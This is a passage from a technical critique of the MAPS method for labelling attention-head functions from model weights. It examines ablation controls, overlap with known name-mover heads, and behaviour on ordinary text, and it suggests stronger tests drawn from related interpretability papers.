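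Huang had a similar difficulty. The five selected heads in GPT-2 small clearly mattered more than random heads for a copying task, but the evidence that they mattered more for copying than for arithmetic was weak (p = 0.078), and it was weaker in a larger run (p = 0.274).

Accuracy is also a poor measure of damage when it starts near 0 or 1. Elhelo and Geva exclude target tasks on which the intact model scores below 0.1, but they seem not to apply this rule to control tasks. The control for verb to past tense in Pythia 12B starts at only 0.03, so it had almost no room to fall, and ends at 0.02. When accuracy starts near 1, an ablation can make the model much less confident without changing its first choice. This may have happened with pronouns in Llama-3.1 8B, where accuracy stays at 0.98. The log-probability of the right answer would show the loss of confidence, and Huang recommends it at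 both extremes.

### Testing on the pairs that ranked the heads

The experiment uses the same 32 countries to rank the heads in Pythia 12B and to test the model after removing heads. This overlap is less serious than choosing heads by their effect on the task and then reporting that effect, because the ranking uses only the weights. But the ranking favors heads that happen to handle those countries, so removing those heads may harm performance on other countries less. Huang uses half the examples to select heads and the other half to test them.

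An easier option for MAPS is to run the ablation on the multi-token capital pairs that Elhelo and Geva collected. There are 30 of these for the Pythia models, and they played no part in the static scores, so the ablation would show whether the effect extends to new countries.

### What a zero does to the model

Zeroing a head gives later layers a vector unlike those they received in training, because a head's output is rarely zero in normal use. Some of the damage may come from this disturbance rather than from the loss of what the head computes. Removing random heads partly controls for this, because it disturbs the model too. But the ranked heads might write larger vectors than random ones, in which case zeroing them would disturb the model more.

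*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes mean ablation as an alternative. It replaces a head's output with the head's average output over a dataset, which keeps the vector closer to its usual range. For MAPS, it would also help distinguish a head that maps each country to its own capital from one that promotes the same ten capitals whatever its input. Averaging the second head's output over the 32 capital prompts would hardly change it, so mean ablation would leave its contribution in place, whereas the first head would lose its mapping. If accuracy still fell to zero, the evidence for the label would be much stronger than it is now.

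Compensation works in the opposite direction and can hide a real effect. Kadem and Zheng point out that if two heads do the same job, removing either one may change little while removing both changes a lot. Large ablations reduce this risk for heads with positive static scores. They don't help if an MLP or a head with a score of zero can supply the answer, so the unchanged pronoun results are not strong evidence that the labels are wrong.

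### Starting from the task

In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) find important heads without looking for any particular operation in the weights. They multiply each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1, and adjust the gates to maximize the model's performance on a task while keeping its weights fixed. Starting from those gate values, they fit the gates twice more, once with slight pressure toward 1 and once toward 0. A head helps with the task if its gate stays high both times, interferes if its gate stays low both times, and is irrelevant if its gate follows the pressure.

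Whether a head helps with a task depends heavily on which other heads are active. On syntax questions in Llama-3.1 8B, 68.5% of heads helped in at least one of ten fits, but only 1.4% helped in all ten. Nam and colleagues conclude that a model contains several sets of heads, with little overlap, that can each do the task. If this also holds for capitals, the collapse in Pythia 12B's accuracy means that removing 75 heads left no complete set that could do the task, not that each of the 75 contributes. When accuracy doesn't fall, another set may be doing the task instead.

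The gates can show whether the heads labelled by MAPS matter, but not whether they compute what their labels describe. One could fit the gates several times on capital prompts in Llama-3.1 8B and check whether the five labelled heads help more often than the rest. Nam and colleagues made a similar comparison on six tasks, including country to capital, and found that heads identified by other researchers' methods had higher scores for helping. Neither paper reports this comparison for MAPS labels.

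In the ten MAPS tasks with worked examples, the model has to work out what the task is as well as perform it. To complete "lovely-> lovelier; edgy-> edgier;" and a new adjective, for example, it has to infer that it should form the comparative. Another experiment by Nam and colleagues shows that a model can fail a prompt with examples even though it can still perform the operation. They trained gates on five tasks to stop a Llama model from learning from examples while preserving its ability to follow instructions. On a sixth task, its accuracy with examples fell to zero. Its accuracy with instructions usually stayed well above zero, and remained robust for country to capital. Anyone repeating the MAPS ablation could guard against this problem by testing the same relation in a plain sentence, as the capital prompt already does.

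## Checking the labels against known heads and ordinary text

Before MAPS, other researchers had run the GPT-2 models on particular tasks and worked out what some of the heads do. Elhelo and Geva check whether MAPS gives those heads the expected labels.

### Name movers and their backups

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences that break off just before a name. In their example, Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, so the right answer is "Mary". To find the heads responsible, they ran the model on a similar sentence with three unrelated names and copied one head's output at a time from that run into the original run. They let the change reach the final scores without passing through other heads, then measured how much the lead of "Mary" over "John" shrank. It shrank sharply for three heads,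 which they called name movers because these heads attend mainly to "Mary" and copy the name they attend to. Two other heads, the negative name movers, lower the score of the name they attend to. When the researchers disabled the name movers, other heads, which they called backups, took over the copying.

MAPS gives the name-copying label to all three name movers and the suppression label to both negative name movers. It also labels 21 other heads as name copiers, six of which are backups, and it misses two backups, one of each kind. The paper's main text counts 25 additional heads and its appendix 21, with no explanation for the difference. The six backups support reading weights because they copy names on this task only when the name movers are off, so someone who watched only the intact model would overlook them.

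For GPT-2 medium, Elhelo and Geva compare the MAPS labels with heads that Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick had found. Some of these heads copy names or colors from earlier in the text, and others supply capitals. MAPS labels all the heads in the first group as name copiers and all those in the second as country-to-capital heads. It also gives these labels to 31 and 15 other heads, respectively. The comparison excludes five heads that a figure in the earlier study marks as movers, because Elhelo and Geva could find no explanation of why they were in that group. It would have been better to report whether MAPS labels them.

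### How independent the agreement is

GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and 24 of them have the name-copying label. Three heads picked at random would all have the label about 0.4% of the time, or about 3% if all 24 were in the upper half of the model and the three were picked from that half. The match is therefore unlikely to be due to chance.

The two methods overlap, however. After finding the name movers, Wang and colleagues also checked them with a weight projection. They took the vector at a name's position after the first MLP, multiplied it by the head's W_VO and the unembedding matrix, and counted how often the same name was among the top five tokens. The name movers scored above 95%, compared with less than 20% for an average head. With the signs reversed, the negative name movers scored 98%, compared with 12% for an average head. MAPS does almost the same calculation, with a stricter k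 of 1 but a lenient threshold of 15%, so it is unsurprising that these five heads received their labels. Elhelo and Geva acknowledge the similarity. The independent evidence comes from the first step, where Wang and colleagues identified the heads by their effect on the model's answers.

Published descriptions of heads can also be wrong. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) re-examined a head in Pythia 160M that an earlier study had described as attending to the previous token. On 150 texts from the Pile, a large collection of varied writing, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. If MAPS disagreed with a description like that, it would be hard to tell which was wrong.

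### The additional heads and head 8.11

Excluding the six backups leaves 15 additional name copiers in GPT-2 small. They could be mistakes, or they could copy names in situations Wang and colleagues didn't study. Elhelo and Geva forced these heads to attend only to the name and found a correlation of 0.94 between their static and inference scores. The p-value they report, 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, is about what a correlation of that size across 15 heads would give.

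This result is more informative than the main experiment's correlations because every head tested has the label, so inactive heads can't inflate it. But the test forces the attention, so the result is evidence only that these heads would copy names if they attended to them.

For head 8.11 (layer 8, head 11, counting from zero), the gap between the static and inference scores for name copying depends on the prompt. The static score is 0.88, or about 116 of the 132 names in the dataset. When the prompt is "This is a document about" followed by a name, the inference score is 0.23, or about 30 names. When two examples of copying, "John->John; Donna->Donna;", come before the name instead, the inference score is 0.92.

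W_VO is identical in both runs, so the difference must come from where the head attends or from the vectors it reads. Attention is the more likely cause, but the paper doesn't report how much attention the name receives in either prompt. Wang and colleagues measured this for the name movers and found that the more attention a head gave to a name, the more strongly it wrote in that name's direction, with a correlation above 0.81.

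Testing head 8.11 only on the neutral prompt could have led someone to reject a correct label. It is just as easy to overestimate how often a head does what its label describes, because MAPS doesn't use W_QK and so can't distinguish 8.11 from a head that almost never attends to names. A few hand-written prompts are also a poor guide to how often 8.11 copies names in ordinary text.

### What heads do on ordinary text

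Elhelo and Geva test heads only on prompts they wrote for a particular relation. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) present an Anthropic tool for examining heads across a broad sample of text and apply it to Claude Haiku 3.5. They conclude that a head's behavior on such a sample rarely matches what a narrow task suggests.

Earlier work had identified one of the heads studied by Luger and colleagues as helping the model keep track of line width. On broad text, it also connects the two parts of a split year, attending from "776" to "1" in 1776, and the parts of a split word, such as "interpret" and "ability". A label for any one of these behaviors would be correct but incomplete. MAPS partly addresses this by allowing a head to have several labels, but it can only label behaviors that a list of token pairs can express, which excludes tracking line width. Luger and colleagues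 also tested one year after another and found, unexpectedly, that the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986.

Another head was known for selecting multiple-choice answers, yet none of the texts that activated it most strongly contained a multiple-choice question. In every example Elhelo and Geva examined, its value-output weights copied whatever it attended to. What it copied depended on its query-key weights, which directed it to a correct answer in one text and to the relevant speaker in another. MAPS could at best label this head "copying", which would be accurate but omit nearly everything distinctive about it.

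A label can also fail because a position holds more than its token. In a text about a trip to Zambia, a third head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a", where an earlier head had written information about Zambia. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. The row of M for "a" does not account for the information about Zambia, so it would poorly predict what any head writes after reading that position.

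These few heads were chosen because they looked interesting, and they come from a model that MAPS has not labelled. They show that such problems exist, but not how many MAPS labels are affected. Anthropic's public demo covers every head in Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, so a researcher could label that model's heads with MAPS and check whether the country-to-capital heads ever attend to countries in ordinary text.

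### Large weights that don't help

The problem may also lie in the weights. A model has to pass information about thousands of tokens through far fewer dimensions, so strengthening one connection can strengthen others as a side effect. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for these side effects in a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters. They multiplied its matrices to get a separate weight for each pair of tokens. Some of these weights pass through a head's W_VO, as the entries of M do, and others connect the input token directly to the output.

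Among the direct connections, the largest weight from "IN" leads to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. Turner and colleagues call such weights interference. They score each weight on its effectiveness, an estimate of how much the model's output probabilities would change without it. They also score its helpfulness, the average rise in the model's loss (its prediction error) when they remove it. The weight to "utions" is about a thousand times less effective than the best weights from "IN". Removing the least effective 70% of all weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, from roughly 3.3. Choosing which weights to remove by their size worked far worse.

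MAPS ranks the scores in each row of M by size, so "Paris" could rank highly for "France" by accident, as "utions" does for "IN". One accident would not produce a label, which requires several correct pairs from the same relation, and Elhelo and Geva found that random matrices almost never get a label. But the accidents may be related, because capitals have similar unembeddings. A head trained to do something else with place names might therefore raise the scores of many capitals at once. This could explain some of the extra labels on known heads. All five name movers in GPT-2 small, including the negative ones, have many labels besides name copying. These labels might describe real functions, like the three behaviors of the line-width head, or by-products of copying names.

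To test whether a relation helps the model predict ordinary text, an experimenter could cancel the relation's entries in M while the model reads. Whenever the head attends to "France", for example, the experimenter would subtract what the head adds to the score of "Paris" and see whether the loss rises. Turner and colleagues found that this calculation takes little compute for weights that lead straight to the output.

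It is unclear how much of this carries over to the models in the MAPS paper. The tiny model has one layer and a residual stream of 256 numbers, and its loss was still falling when training stopped. Larger models have more room in the residual stream, but they also have more to store there. Large weights also aren't always misleading. For one component that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights were among the most helpful.

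### Descriptions that people judged by reading

GPT-4o's free-form descriptions have had even less testing on a running model than the labels. For each head, Elhelo and Geva chose the 30 tokens whose embeddings W_VO lengthens most relative to their original length. They listed the five highest-scoring outputs for each token and asked GPT-4o to describe any pattern. It found one in 62% of the 2,224 heads in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B. One Pythia head, for example, maps "week" to "month" and "month" to "year".

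Five graduate students then checked a random sample of 272 heads. GPT-4o was right about whether there was a pattern in 80% of cases. Most of its errors (87%, or about 17% of the whole sample) were descriptions of patterns that the students couldn't see, and these made up roughly a quarter of all its descriptions. When the students could see a pattern, GPT-4o nearly always described it, and they rated less than 2% of those descriptions "poor".

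The students saw the same token lists as GPT-4o, so their ratings measure how well its descriptions fit the lists. A description could get the top rating even if the head never does what the list suggests.

### Two stronger tests

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, also start from the weights but score their descriptions on text. They use singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into separate directions ordered by strength, and take the top three directions from each head's two matrices in Llama 3.2-1B. They run the model on five million tokens from the Pile and have a language model describe what the 16 passages that most activate each direction have in common. They score the description on 28 passages, eight of which activate the direction, by how well it predicts which ones do.

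The score is F1, which combines the share of predicted passages that are correct with the share of active passages found. Several directions in one head concern Christmas and Halloween and score 0.93 to 1.00, but many other directions score zero. Cho and colleagues give 0.143 as the score for random guessing, but predicting that all 28 passages are active would score 0.44, a more demanding baseline. They warn that this kind of scoring can produce plausible descriptions even for random directions, so they don't treat high scores as proof. As a causal check, they set the strength of one holiday direction to zero, and the head's attention from "pumpkin" to the related holiday words weakened.

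The same scoring would work for MAPS. A description like "extends time periods" should predict the passages where its head promotes "month" after reading "week". Shuffling the descriptions among heads would give a baseline.

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, go further and use their explanations in place of a model's real attention. They show a language model examples of where a head attends, and it writes a Python program that predicts the head's attention from the text alone. They score each program by how much its predictions overlap with the real attention on new children's stories, and a perfect match scores 100%. The best available program for each head averages 69% in GPT-2 small and 79% in a Llama model with three billion parameters, though an appendix gives 61% for GPT-2. When they replace the real attention in the best-matching 25% of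 heads with the programs' output, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rises by as little as 16% on average.

In one control, programs from the wrong category raised perplexity by more than 1,000% once 5 to 10% of heads had been replaced, so the details of the programs matter. In GPT-2 and the larger Llama model, setting the same heads to zero was worse than using the programs. In TinyLlama, the two did equally well until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced. Many of the best-matching heads attend mostly to the first token and contribute little, so almost any harmless substitute would work.

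Hayes and colleagues replace heads' attention patterns and leave W_VO unchanged, so their results don't test MAPS labels. A version for MAPS would instead keep a head's attention pattern and replace W_VO with a simple table that raises "Paris" for "France", "Cairo" for "Egypt" and so on, and writes nothing for other tokens. If the loss on ordinary text stayed close to normal, and clearly below its level with the head set to zero, the label would describe most of what the head contributes.
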